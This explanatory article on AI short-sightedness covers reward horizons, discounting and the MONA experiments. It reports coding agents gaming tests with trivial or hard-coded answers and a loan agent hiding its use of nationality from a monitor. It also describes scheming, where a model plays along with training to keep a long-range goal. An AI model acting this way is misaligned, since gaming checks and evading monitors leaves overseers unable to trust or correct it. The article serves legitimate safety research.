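# Why trained AI systems act short-sightedly: model, training, deployment or market

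## What does it mean for an AI system to be short-sighted?

Short-sightedness, or myopia, is the tendency of a decision-maker to give later consequences little or no weight. In artificial intelligence, the word describes varied behavior, such as a game-playing program that grabs points but loses the match, a chatbot that flatters its user, or a software agent that stops at the first result that looks finished. Explanations differ on whether the cause lies in the limits of what current neural networks can compute, in training that scores a system only over a certain stretch of time, in the conditions under which companies run the finished product, or in the commercial pressure on those companies.

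A repair to parse_crontab, a small Python library that reads job timetables, shows why behaviour alone rarely settles whether an AI system is short-sighted. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) to make the library work under Python 3. The code relied on xrange, a Python 2 function that Python 3 lacks. The project's own developers had fixed this for the whole file by defining the missing name at the top. The agent rewrote only the calls inside the one function that the task exercised. Both repairs passed the tests for that task and the next one, but code added later used xrange again. When the agent then had to make the library accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays, it succeeded on top of the developers' repair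 but failed on top of its own, where eight of ten tests stopped at an undefined name in code unrelated to weekdays.

Calling the agent's patch short-sighted may be a little harsh, because the developers wrote the new code with their own fix already in place. A maintainer who had started from the agent's version would have hit the error at once and presumably dealt with it.

It is also unclear how common such cases are. Across 1,996 paired tasks, Pan and colleagues found that agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer later tasks when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers' changes. But the deficit disappeared where the agents' earlier code still passed all the earlier tests, as it did in the crontab case. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does report a penalty under a similar condition. When human and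 agent code both passed the first round of tests, the success rate on a follow-on task was up to 13.1 points lower if the agent inherited agent code rather than human code, although agent code did as well or better in four of sixteen pairings of model and benchmark. The two teams used different models and built their tasks differently, so their findings may not conflict. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a compiler patch that passed its tests but deleted an interface that later development needed.

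If the crontab patch does deserve to be called short-sighted, it could still have any of several causes. The model may never have computed that other code in the file might need the same name, or it may have computed this but given it no weight against finishing the task. Its training may have scored patches only by the tests for a single task, so that later effects on the code never changed the training signal. The test conditions alone might have been enough, since Pan and colleagues started every task in a fresh session, hid the tests from the agent, and used instructions of about two dozen words. The market may also have contributed, because a company that sells coding agents on their scores at single tasks has little reason to train for anything else. Or the agent may just have made a poor repair, as an inexperienced programmer might, for reasons unrelated to time.

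Experiments on reward hacking (obtaining the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage) show the same ambiguity. In *SpecBench* (2026), an agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, a program passed the visible tests but failed when a held-out test combined its features. The wording of a task also matters. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that three commercial coding agents each hard-coded the test answers in at most 2.1% of 145 clearly specified problems, compared with 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones, though that is only two to four problems out of nine.

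### How training scores behaviour

A policy is the rule, learned in training, that a system uses to pick its next action or word based on what it has seen. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up the reward before starting afresh, and the return is the total that training tries to raise. Sutton and Barto (2018) give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples of episodes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. They explain in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that each episode begins independently of how the previous one ended.

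Language models go through several kinds of training, and each scores the model's output only up to some point. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it towards responses that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. The rating usually applies to a finished response. Reinforcement learning on task outcomes replaces the rating with a check on the result. For a coding agent, a program runs the tests and rewards the agent if they pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways coding agents can satisfy such a check without doing the task, such as fitting code to the set-up of a visible test.

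Later growth of the library falls outside all of this, unless somebody builds an episode long enough to contain it.

### The discounted return

Within an episode, the designer also decides how much a late reward counts. The usual device is the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Writing r_t for the reward at step t, the return is

G = Σ γ^t r_t = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

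When γ = 0, only the first term remains, and Sutton and Barto call an agent with this objective "myopic". As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the sum is 1/(1−γ), which researchers use as a rough effective horizon, as *POMRL* (2022) does.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter definition, which is the number of steps that hold all but a small share ε of the total weight. The weight left after n steps is γ^n of the total, so n is the logarithm of ε divided by the logarithm of γ, rounded up. With ε at 1%, the two measures compare as follows.

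| γ | Rough horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold 99% of the weight | Weight on a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 0.37 |

For γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a little over a third of the weight lies beyond the rough horizon, so the horizon is only a guide to scale. The scale still matters because changing γ alone can reverse which of two paths scores best, as two toy problems in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrate.

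A step also has no fixed length in real time. For a language model, it might be one token, one command or one whole reply, so a horizon of 100 steps could cover a paragraph of text or an afternoon of work by an agent. If the designer treats a whole reply as one action with one reward, there are no later rewards for γ to discount.

Discounting and the end of the episode are separate limits on how far ahead a system is trained to look. The course notes *RL Basics* present both as ways to keep the total reward finite, either by going on forever with γ below 1 or by stopping after a fixed number of steps. A coding agent trained with γ = 1 on episodes of one task each would weigh every step of the task equally and give next month's maintenance no weight. According to *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field, practitioners often optimise the undiscounted sum but use a discount factor when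 estimating future reward, so a γ in a published recipe does not always describe the objective.

"Greedy" is a looser word than "myopic". A greedy policy takes the option that scores best now, so whether it is short-sighted depends on what the score includes. If the score is only the next reward, choosing greedily amounts to setting γ = 0. But the expected return under the best possible policy already counts later rewards, so a policy that is greedy with respect to that score is optimal. Even a myopic agent can maximise the whole return if its actions affect only the immediate reward, because, as Sutton and Barto point out, it can then maximise each reward separately.

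### What people mean by "myopic"

"Short-sighted" has at least three meanings in discussions of AI, and much of the argument about whether language models are short-sighted comes from people switching between those meanings.

In one sense, which concerns computation, a system is myopic if nothing inside it represents later steps and uses them to choose the present one. Experiments on language models' internal workings can test whether they have this ability to look ahead.

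A system can also be short-sighted in its preferences. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) write the subjective value of an option as V = λ(t) · r, where r is the reward and λ(t) is a weight that depends on the delay t. A system whose λ falls steeply with delay will take a small reward soon over a large one later, even if it has predicted both outcomes correctly.

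Impatience is different from having a short time horizon, which is the moment at which someone will judge the result. One study tested this by offering a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. If the money has to arrive within, say, three years, choosing the six-month offer shows no impatience, because the other offer cannot pay out in time. Under such deadlines, the model still took the ten-year offer about half the time, and its answer followed the order in which the options appeared. A test that only counted long-term answers would have scored those choices as patience.

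The remaining use of the term describes the training process. Training is consequence-blind when the model's outputs do not affect the data or the reward it receives later. Pretraining on a fixed body of text fits this description. The model's predictions do not change the next token in the document, so training does not reward steering the text towards something easier to predict. The model can still learn to look ahead, because computing how the opponent would reply helps it predict a strong chess player's next move from the record of a game. Its behaviour need not be short-sighted either, since a model trained on the writing of people who plan for decades can produce plans that span decades. The description fits less well once the training text includes the model's own earlier output. It does not fit reinforcement learning over several steps, where an early action changes the policy's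 next input.

A system can have either of these properties without the other. A program can search twenty moves ahead and give the twentieth almost no weight. A policy can also serve the long run without computing anything about it. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that earns 1 for each empty can it collects and loses 3 if it runs its battery flat and needs rescue. Training over a long enough horizon may leave it with a rule as simple as "when the battery is low, recharge". Training has already taken the later consequences into account, so the robot can follow this rule without looking ahead.

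Two other failings look like myopia from outside. The first is too little exploration, where a system settles on an option it knows and never tries the alternatives. A short horizon can cause this, because the benefits of information come later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that scores actions by reward alone with one that also scores them for the information they provide. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown rewards). At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded more often, by 7 points on diagnosis and 22 on the bandit. But a system with any horizon can explore too little if its early estimates are overconfident or its way of trying alternatives is poor, and a larger γ would not fix either fault.

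Short-sightedness can also mean failing to carry out long tasks. Pan and colleagues describe a second repair, to a library called python_unidiff, in which the agent split text into lines and lost the line endings. It could not see the tests that would have exposed the mistake. In the next task the agent read its own earlier code, copied the faulty logic into a new place, and failed again. This was an ordinary error that carried over into later work, and an agent with no preference for the near term could make it too.

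### Three senses of "intrinsic"

People who say that short-sightedness is intrinsic to AI models can mean claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim about why an AI system is short-sighted is that its architecture forces it to be, so no training could produce a far-sighted policy in that network. One counterexample would refute this claim, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence for it.

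A more moderate claim is that gradient-based learning favours short-sightedness. This kind of learning adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, each in the direction that improves the score. A reward that comes soon after the action that caused it is easier to trace to that action than one that comes a thousand actions later. The network might therefore learn short-term habits first and keep them, even when the objective rewards long-term results. Researchers could test this by varying the objective and checking whether the short-sightedness persists.

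The weakest claim is that short-sightedness is stored in the weights after training, so it remains when the model is used in a different product. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offer some evidence that a time preference can be stored this way. They traced one to layers 17 to 35 of the Qwen model, and adding a fixed vector to the activity at layer 22 raised the odds of a long-term over a short-term completion by a factor of about 3.4. They tested one small model on a narrow set of tasks, and they call the steering result suggestive. Even a much stronger result of this kind wouldn't show where the preference came from, because everything a model learns is stored in its weights, including what it learns from a narrow reward. A trait can therefore be intrinsic in the sense of "stored in the weights" and still be a product of training. Only the claims about architecture and gradient-based learning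 are alternatives to the view that a different objective would have produced a different model.

### From funding to behaviour

People choose the training signal, and they have reasons for what they choose. The whole sequence, as the market explanation would have it, runs:

funding and competition → company targets → training signal → learned policy → deployment limits → observed behaviour

Here is an invented history of how the crontab patch might have come about. Investors want evidence of progress this quarter, so the company picks a well-known coding benchmark as its target. Standard benchmarks, as Pan and colleagues point out, start each task from the developers' code and score it only by its own tests. The training team builds rewards that work the same way, and the resulting policy fixes whatever the tests cover. The product then runs that policy inside a scaffold, the software that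 supplies its tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. This scaffold starts each job with no memory of the last, and the system produces the patch. Each step is plausible, but each would need its own evidence.

On this account, "the reward covered only one task" and "the market favoured quick wins" are the nearer and more distant causes in a single explanation. In the same way, a lorry can crash both because its brakes were worn and because the haulage firm had cut its maintenance budget, and an inquiry need not choose between them. If the market affected the model only through the reward, then a company under the same pressure that used a longer reward horizon should get a more far-sighted model.

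The accounts do conflict when they disagree about how the short-sighted behaviour comes about. Competition might lead a company to cap the length of each run to save money, without changing the policy. The market would then have made the behaviour short-sighted but not the model, and lifting the cap would change what the agent does with the same weights. Accounts of the same step in the causal chain can also rule each other out. A policy that cannot represent the library's future might write the same patch as one that can but was never rewarded for doing so. An easy way to start telling them apart is to state in the instruction that the library will keep growing, which should help the second policy much more than the first.

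## How does the reward horizon used in training shape behaviour?

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or follow a path that yields nothing until the fifth step, when it yields 10 points. With a discount factor of γ, those 10 points are worth 10γ^5 when the agent chooses. Training therefore favours the long path only if 10γ^5 > 1, so γ must be above roughly 0.63. If training works as intended, an agent with γ = 0.9 should wait, and one with γ = 0.5 should take the single point.

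If the episode ends after three steps, the 10 points would come too late to count, so the long path scores nothing even at γ = 1. Anyone who saw only the finished agents would have trouble telling this case from a low γ, since both agents take the point.

A designer can also restore the far-sighted choice without a long horizon. If γ is 0, so that only the immediate reward counts, an overseer (a person, or a program that stands in for one) can add 2 points of approval when the agent takes the first step of the long path. The agent then takes that step because the alternative gives only 1 point, even though training never connected the step with the 10 points at the end.

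| Training set-up | Score for taking the point | Score for starting the long path | Choice that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, long episode | 1 | 0.31 | Take the point |
| γ = 0.9, long episode | 1 | 5.90 | Start the long path |
| γ = 1, episode ends after three steps | 1 | 0 | Take the point |
| γ = 0, plus 2 points of approval | 1 | 2 | Start the long path |

Approving one step is enough only if the agent can no longer collect the single point after it leaves. If the agent can turn back and collect it at any time, the overseer has to give more than 1 point for every step that otherwise earns nothing. The overseer also has to judge the path correctly, because an agent trained this way will start down a path that leads to no reward just as readily if the overseer approves it.

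All four kinds of training could start with the same network, equally able to predict the 10 points. They differ only in whether they reward a policy that pursues those points.

### Why designers choose short horizons

A perfect learner with perfect information would collect the most reward with a horizon that covers the whole task. Real learners are far from perfect and have limited information, so they can collect more reward with a shorter horizon.

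A longer reward horizon makes it harder to learn which actions work, because the return that follows an action includes more noise from later events unrelated to it. If every step adds independent noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted return is 1/(1 − γ²) times the variance of a single step. That factor is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99, so an agent with the longer horizon would need roughly ten times as many trials to detect the same difference between two actions.

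The learning algorithm must also work out which earlier action earned a late reward, a problem called credit assignment. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) explains how two common algorithms handle it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. An action that raises this estimate can get credit before the reward arrives. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic, so it runs the same task several times, scores each run by comparing its total reward with the group's average, and applies that score to every token in the run. A good early move in a run that later fails therefore gets the same low score as the mistake that caused the failure. If all the runs earn the same total, the algorithm learns nothing from them.

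How well training credits early actions for a late reward seems to depend a lot on the algorithm and the size of the model. Dubey and colleagues cite experiments by Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) on text-based games, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 59% of attempts at one task after training with PPO and 2% after GRPO. On the harder of two tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded in 72% of attempts after PPO and 36% after GRPO. Both algorithms use gradients to adjust the network, so these results give only limited support to the idea that gradient-based learning itself favours the short term.

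Even a good critic can't help with a path the agent never tries. If acting lowers reward at first and the benefit comes much later, an agent early in training may find that doing almost nothing scores best. It then stops producing the long sequences of actions that would have shown the benefit. Dubey and colleagues call this an "inaction ravine", and they suggest starting the agent from a small library of useful sequences produced by simple rules.

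Inaccurate predictions are another reason to plan over a short horizon. If an agent's model of the world gets each step right nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, every step of a five-step forecast is right 59% of the time, compared with only 12% for a twenty-step forecast. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent planning with a model estimated from limited data can end up with a better policy if it uses a smaller γ than the one that will be used to judge it. With a larger γ, more policies can rank as the best, depending on the details of the model, so the planner has more opportunity to fit the model's mistakes. The best γ for planning rises as the data grow and the model improves.

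A small γ is therefore poor evidence about what the designer values. A team that cares only about results over a thousand steps may still train or plan over fifty because its data can't support a longer horizon.

### MONA, a controlled test

A researcher can isolate the horizon's effect by training the same model twice on the same rewards and changing only how far back those rewards travel. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, a paper on preventing multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses an earlier step to set up an undeserved high score at a later one. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method is the γ = 0 case from the example above, with an overseer who supplies the foresight.

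Where ordinary reinforcement learning picks each action to maximise the discounted return, MONA picks the action at step t to maximise

r_t + a_t

where r_t is the immediate reward and a_t is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make that estimate without looking at how the action turned out. Unlike a plain γ = 0 agent, a MONA agent can do things whose whole value lies in the future, provided that the overseer sees the value too.

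Farquhar and colleagues used three environments. Two involved a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had only two steps per episode, so "long horizon" there means that the reward for step two also affects what the model learns about step one.

In the coding task, the model read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass those tests. A separate model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Passing the tests counted ten times as much as that grade, and long programs lost a few points. The training set had 649 problems, with another 500 for evaluation.

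After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that return a constant. The short-horizon agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned higher measured reward but did worse on good-quality held-out tests.

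The reward for step one did little to encourage good tests under either method. Ten copies of a correct but trivial test could earn full marks, so narrow and varied tests scored about equally well at that step. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewarded narrow tests for making step two easy. The short horizon removed that incentive, and the agent presumably kept writing reasonable tests because training gave it no reason to change the model's existing behaviour.

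The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, because it otherwise solved these problems too well for training to show any improvement. They believe this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways. They say that without the instruction, ordinary training still produced the hack, but the MONA agent learned nothing new.

In the second environment, the model processed invented loan applications. It had to summarise each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

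The short-horizon agent roughly reached that ceiling. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it and hardly ever triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality in the application, this agent's score fell sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting its decisions. The same change made little difference to the short-horizon agent. Both results come from five runs.

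A later revision of the paper reports an experiment that complicates the account of monitoring. The team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still left nationality out of its summaries while using it in its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before the experiment. The longer horizon rewarded the agent for using nationality, but earlier training seems to have influenced whether the agent mentioned it.

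The team also tried basing approval on outcomes in the same task. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the job from each summary, then rewarded the summary according to the result. Training still optimised one step at a time, but decisions came to depend on nationality again because the reward for that step now depended on the outcome of the whole task. γ and episode length can therefore give a misleading picture of how far ahead a system is trained to look, since the reward for a single step may already depend on later outcomes.

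The third environment is a grid, usually four by four, in which an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera and then delivering both. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most half a point, and delivering two boxes always earns more over the full episode than delivering one.

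For the main results, the researchers calculated the best policy for each horizon instead of training a network. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, policies with very short horizons often failed to get even one box into the hole, but some intermediate horizon still worked well without cheating. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, cheating appeared only at longer horizons.

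When a small neural network was also trained on the grid, ordinary training led it to block the camera, and MONA led it to push in a single box. Even a network that always cheated at the start stopped cheating under MONA. This is useful evidence because the network was already using the cheat and didn't need to discover it, yet the shorter horizon alone was enough to make it stop.

### What the short horizon costs

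MONA gives up some measured reward almost by definition, since it doesn't maximise the total. Whether that is a real loss depends on how good the reward is. In the coding task, the agent with less measured reward wrote better programs. In the loan task, the gap above 0.4 came entirely from information that the agent wasn't supposed to use. The researchers built a flaw into all three environments that an agent trained with a long horizon could exploit, so these experiments can't show how much MONA would lose on a task with a sound reward.

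In principle, a one-step agent need not perform worse than one with a longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the one-step agent is optimal if the approval equals the value of the best achievable future, just as a greedy policy is optimal when its score already counts later rewards. In the example at the start, perfect approval for the first step of the long path would be close to 10 points, so the agent would not need a longer horizon to choose it. They also prove that if the approval reflects what an expert could achieve from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

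Real overseers are less reliable, and they can't approve of what they don't understand. The MONA paper gives the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert observers at first took it for a mistake. An overseer scoring moves by how promising they looked would probably have given it a low score, so an agent trained on that approval would have had little chance of learning it. The paper advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because of this limitation and because people could still catch most reward hacking in those systems.

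The method also does not address failures that occur within a single step, such as a reply that flatters the user. It does not guarantee that a policy has no longer-range aims, since a model might have acquired them in earlier training.

Training over a longer horizon doesn't guarantee far-sighted behaviour either. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could earn more over the series by letting whichever had the higher limit win at a very low price. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained them on rewards from the whole series. The agents tried such deals during training and earned more when they did, but they ended up bidding to their limits, as the short-horizon agents had. Farquhar and colleagues think the learning set-up caused this, because both agents were changing at once and the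 episodes were much longer. If so, this is the credit assignment problem again. An observer might have called the resulting agents short-sighted despite their long training horizon.

Extending the horizon part of the way can reduce the total reward an agent collects. The paper gives a three-step problem in which an agent that considers one step collects 91 points and an agent that considers two steps ends with −91. The move with the best immediate reward happens to lead to the best outcome, while the move that looks best over two steps leads to a large loss on the third. Only a horizon that covers the whole problem guarantees the highest total.

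### Networks that learn to look ahead

MONA changes what training rewards, but it does not settle whether networks can learn to look ahead. Two studies have found that game-playing networks can.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Leela normally combines this network with a search through possible continuations, but the study ran the network alone, so it had to choose a move in a single pass. The positions studied had one clear best line of play. Overwriting the network's internal activity at the square where a later move in that line would land harmed its choice of the current move far more than overwriting most other squares did. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

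For each position in its training games, Leela searched ahead, and its network learned to reproduce the search's preferences among moves and predict the result of the game. A process outside the network had therefore already looked ahead, much as the overseer does in MONA, and the network had to assess only the position on the board. Yet a network can't easily match the results of a search without working out some of what the search found, and this one appears to have learned to do so.

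*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban from reward alone, with no search algorithm to imitate and no built-in model of the game. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push into a corner can make the level impossible. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read, from the agent's internal activity, which way it would later push a box off each square. These revealed a plan for moves the agent had not yet made. When they edited the plan inside the network, the agent changed its route to match. The plans emerged in training at around the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before it moved.

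The interventions are stronger evidence of look-ahead than prediction alone. A classifier might pick up information that the network holds but never uses, but if editing that information changes the move, it plays a part in the choice. Because both networks are trained models, the findings rule out a general claim that learned networks cannot look ahead. They don't establish how far ahead such networks look in less tidy settings, since chess and Sokoban have fixed rules and a mistake in either tends to show up within a few dozen moves. The researchers in the chess study also chose positions that suited the question.

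### When the horizon reverses the choice

A change of horizon can make a gamble a sensible choice. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game. A player starts with $1 and may flip one of two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance. A player who runs out of money has to stop but owes nothing further.

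Which of two simple plans earns more on average depends on the number of rounds, n. A player who flips only silver ends with n + 1 dollars. A player who flips gold once and then only silver has an even chance of ending with n + 10 dollars or nothing, an average of (n + 10)/2 dollars. With three rounds, the gold plan averages $6.50 and the silver plan $4. With ten rounds, the gold plan averages $10 and the silver plan $11. The averages are equal at eight rounds. If the player can mix the coins freely, the decision at three rounds is closer, but starting with gold is still better, averaging $6.88 against $6.50 for starting with silver.

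The player's taste for risk is the same in the short game and the long one. A bankrupt player loses all the remaining rounds, so bankruptcy does less harm when few are left. The rule about debt also matters, because without it the gold coin would be worth nothing on average and silver would be the better choice in a game of any length.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of this. When the budget is small, a short horizon pushes a reward-maximising agent towards risk and a long one towards safety, sometimes excessive caution. With a large enough budget, the effect disappears and the agent takes whichever action earns the most reward on average. They point out that this can set an agent against the person it works for, who may care about a longer period or have to pay the debts the agent leaves behind. Larger penalties for disaster won't necessarily help, because the agent can't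 lose more than its remaining budget and any penalty beyond that doesn't affect its choice.

These results are theorems and calculated optimal policies, and the team trained no model. The team did test five existing language models on the coin game, stating the number of rounds in the prompt. All five chose silver when there were ten rounds. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose gold when the prompt allowed plenty of reasoning and silver when it told them to reason as little as possible. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. The test was meant only as a qualitative illustration, and the models are now well over a year old. It's still a useful warning about judging foresight from choices, because in the three-round game the cautious choice, which might have looked far-sighted, came from the models that had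 reasoned less.

Dubey and colleagues use the term "reward-horizon inversion" for cases where a short scoring window makes a good action look bad. In their simulators of a national economy, an agent sets a policy and the simulator calculates its effect on inflation, output and similar quantities. The score is a loss, the weighted squared distance of those quantities from their targets. Policy takes several quarters to work, so a short window can include the harm and miss much of the benefit.

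The evidence comes from hand-picked actions scored over a short horizon. In a simulated recession, a small cut (presumably in interest rates) raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. After a shock to firms' costs, a hike raised the loss from 2,664 to 2,996. During stagflation (high inflation with weak output), a small hike lowered the loss from 334 to 333 when the weights emphasised inflation, but a larger hike under the standard weights raised it from 369 to 378.

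An agent trained on these scores would have reason to leave the economy alone in a recession. It is less clear whether this would be short-sighted, because the paper gives no long-run scores for the same actions. The paper assumes that a cut would help eventually, since that is the usual view of such a policy, but acknowledges that the short-run scores don't show an action to be bad over a longer period. They don't show it to be good either. The stagflation results also changed sign with the size of the hike and the choice of weights, so the horizon is not the only part of the objective that could be at fault.

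The team released the paper before filling in its results for trained models. It plans to compare scoring over a single step with scoring over four, eight and twelve quarters. If the cuts that lose at one step win at twelve quarters from the same starting state, the team will have measured the inversion in the simulator.

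## Can a model trained over short episodes acquire longer-range goals?

MONA's short horizon removed behaviour that only a longer horizon would have rewarded. A model trained this way might still have goals that extend beyond the end of an episode, even if training never counts anything that happens after it. Training responds to what a model does, and models with different goals can behave the same way.

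A stamp-collecting AI might receive a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. Training might give it the goal of collecting as many stamps as possible that day, or as many as possible over all time. On a day when it can't affect the future supply of stamps, it would collect the same stamps and earn the same reward with either goal, so the reward wouldn't favor one goal over the other.

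Now suppose that on one day in a hundred the AI can collect six stamps and order two hundred more, which will arrive after training has ended. The long-term collector places the order and earns four fewer points than its rival. Training now pushes against the long-term goal, but only weakly, because the loss is four points out of about 1,000.

A long-term collector that understood how training works might even decline the order, because a low score could lead training to change its goal, and it would then collect fewer stamps in later years. By declining, it would earn the full ten points, and training would again have nothing to correct. AI safety researchers call this scheming, or deceptive alignment.

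A short reward horizon therefore removes one cause of long-range goals. They could still develop if something else in training produces them.

### Where the episode really ends

How much training leaves open depends on where the episode ends, and designers can misjudge where that is. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, distinguishes the episode designers have in mind, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, from the "incentivized episode" that training actually rewards. The incentivized episode is the period in which an action's consequences can affect later updates to the model's weights. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't be longer than six months, and it may be much shorter.

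Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. Standard policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it earned more reward, teach the agent to take the point. Doing so earns it 11 points instead of 10 on a day that began with a gift, and 1 instead of 0 on any other day. The update doesn't reinforce the previous day's choice to give. Carlsmith isn't sure that this always holds. If the agent can't tell whether a day began with a gift, the days that did might bring more reward than it expected and so strengthen whatever it tends to do on them.

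Designers can also lengthen the episode by accident. If a lab edits the rewards for old episodes, a model that cares about its recorded reward has a reason to protect that record for as long as anyone could change it.

Some apparently long-range goals could therefore arise because training rewarded outcomes over a longer period than anyone noticed. Goals that extend beyond even that period are harder to explain.

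### Imitation and simplicity

A language model could pick up far-sighted behaviour from the people it learned to imitate. If a user asks how a famous entrepreneur would run a company, the model has to predict the decisions of someone who plans years ahead, and it can keep acting as that person for as long as the conversation continues. Later training on short tasks might not remove this ability, since users have often found prompts, called jailbreaks, that get a model to play a role despite its later training. A stamp-collecting AI built from such a model might start acting like a man building a collection for his grandchildren.

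A model could acquire long-range goals from pretraining even if the training signal has no faults, because pretraining rewards accurate portrayals of people who plan ahead. However, playing a planner for one conversation is very different from having the same goal in every conversation. The training text also depicts many impatient people, and it is not obvious why the model would come to resemble the patient ones instead.

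Another possible source is a preference for simple goals. "Collect stamps" is a shorter rule than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight", and training may favour the shorter rule if both earn the same reward. Carlsmith makes the related point that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem might acquire the goal of solving it, and could keep that goal after the five minutes are up. Even if the model learns to work within a limit, it may measure that limit in tokens or mouse clicks, and it is unclear how this would carry over to calendar time once the model acts in the outside world.

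Simplicity may not count for much, though. Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty and uses at most 1% of its capacity for them. A goal that avoids one such concept then saves no more than a millionth of the model's parameters. Scheming also takes extra computation. If the network can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and it needs ten of them to work out that it should play along with training, that is 0.1% of its steps, a proportion a thousand times larger than the share of parameters the simpler goal saved.

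Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and a share of parameters is hard to compare with a share of steps. A long-term collector that never thinks about training would also avoid the extra reasoning, but training could then correct it whenever its goal affected its behaviour. In Carlsmith's example, the maths model spends its five minutes writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, and training penalises it for the missing answer. Designers can look for such goals by offering the model less reward now in exchange for more of what it wants later, then penalising it if it accepts. The test works best before the model understands that it is in training, because afterwards it might decline the offer as part of a longer plan.

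A model's goals may also have no time horizon. Carlsmith points out that a model could have the goal of answering honestly without having any goal about the answer's consequences.

### Rewards that contain a forecast

A reward can arrive immediately and still depend on someone's view of the distant future, as the approval in MONA does. Suppose a coding agent adds one feature to a product in each episode, and a programmer scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract over several years. An agent that can estimate this itself will find features that score well. Training therefore rewards the agent for thinking about growth over several years, even though every episode ends with the score.

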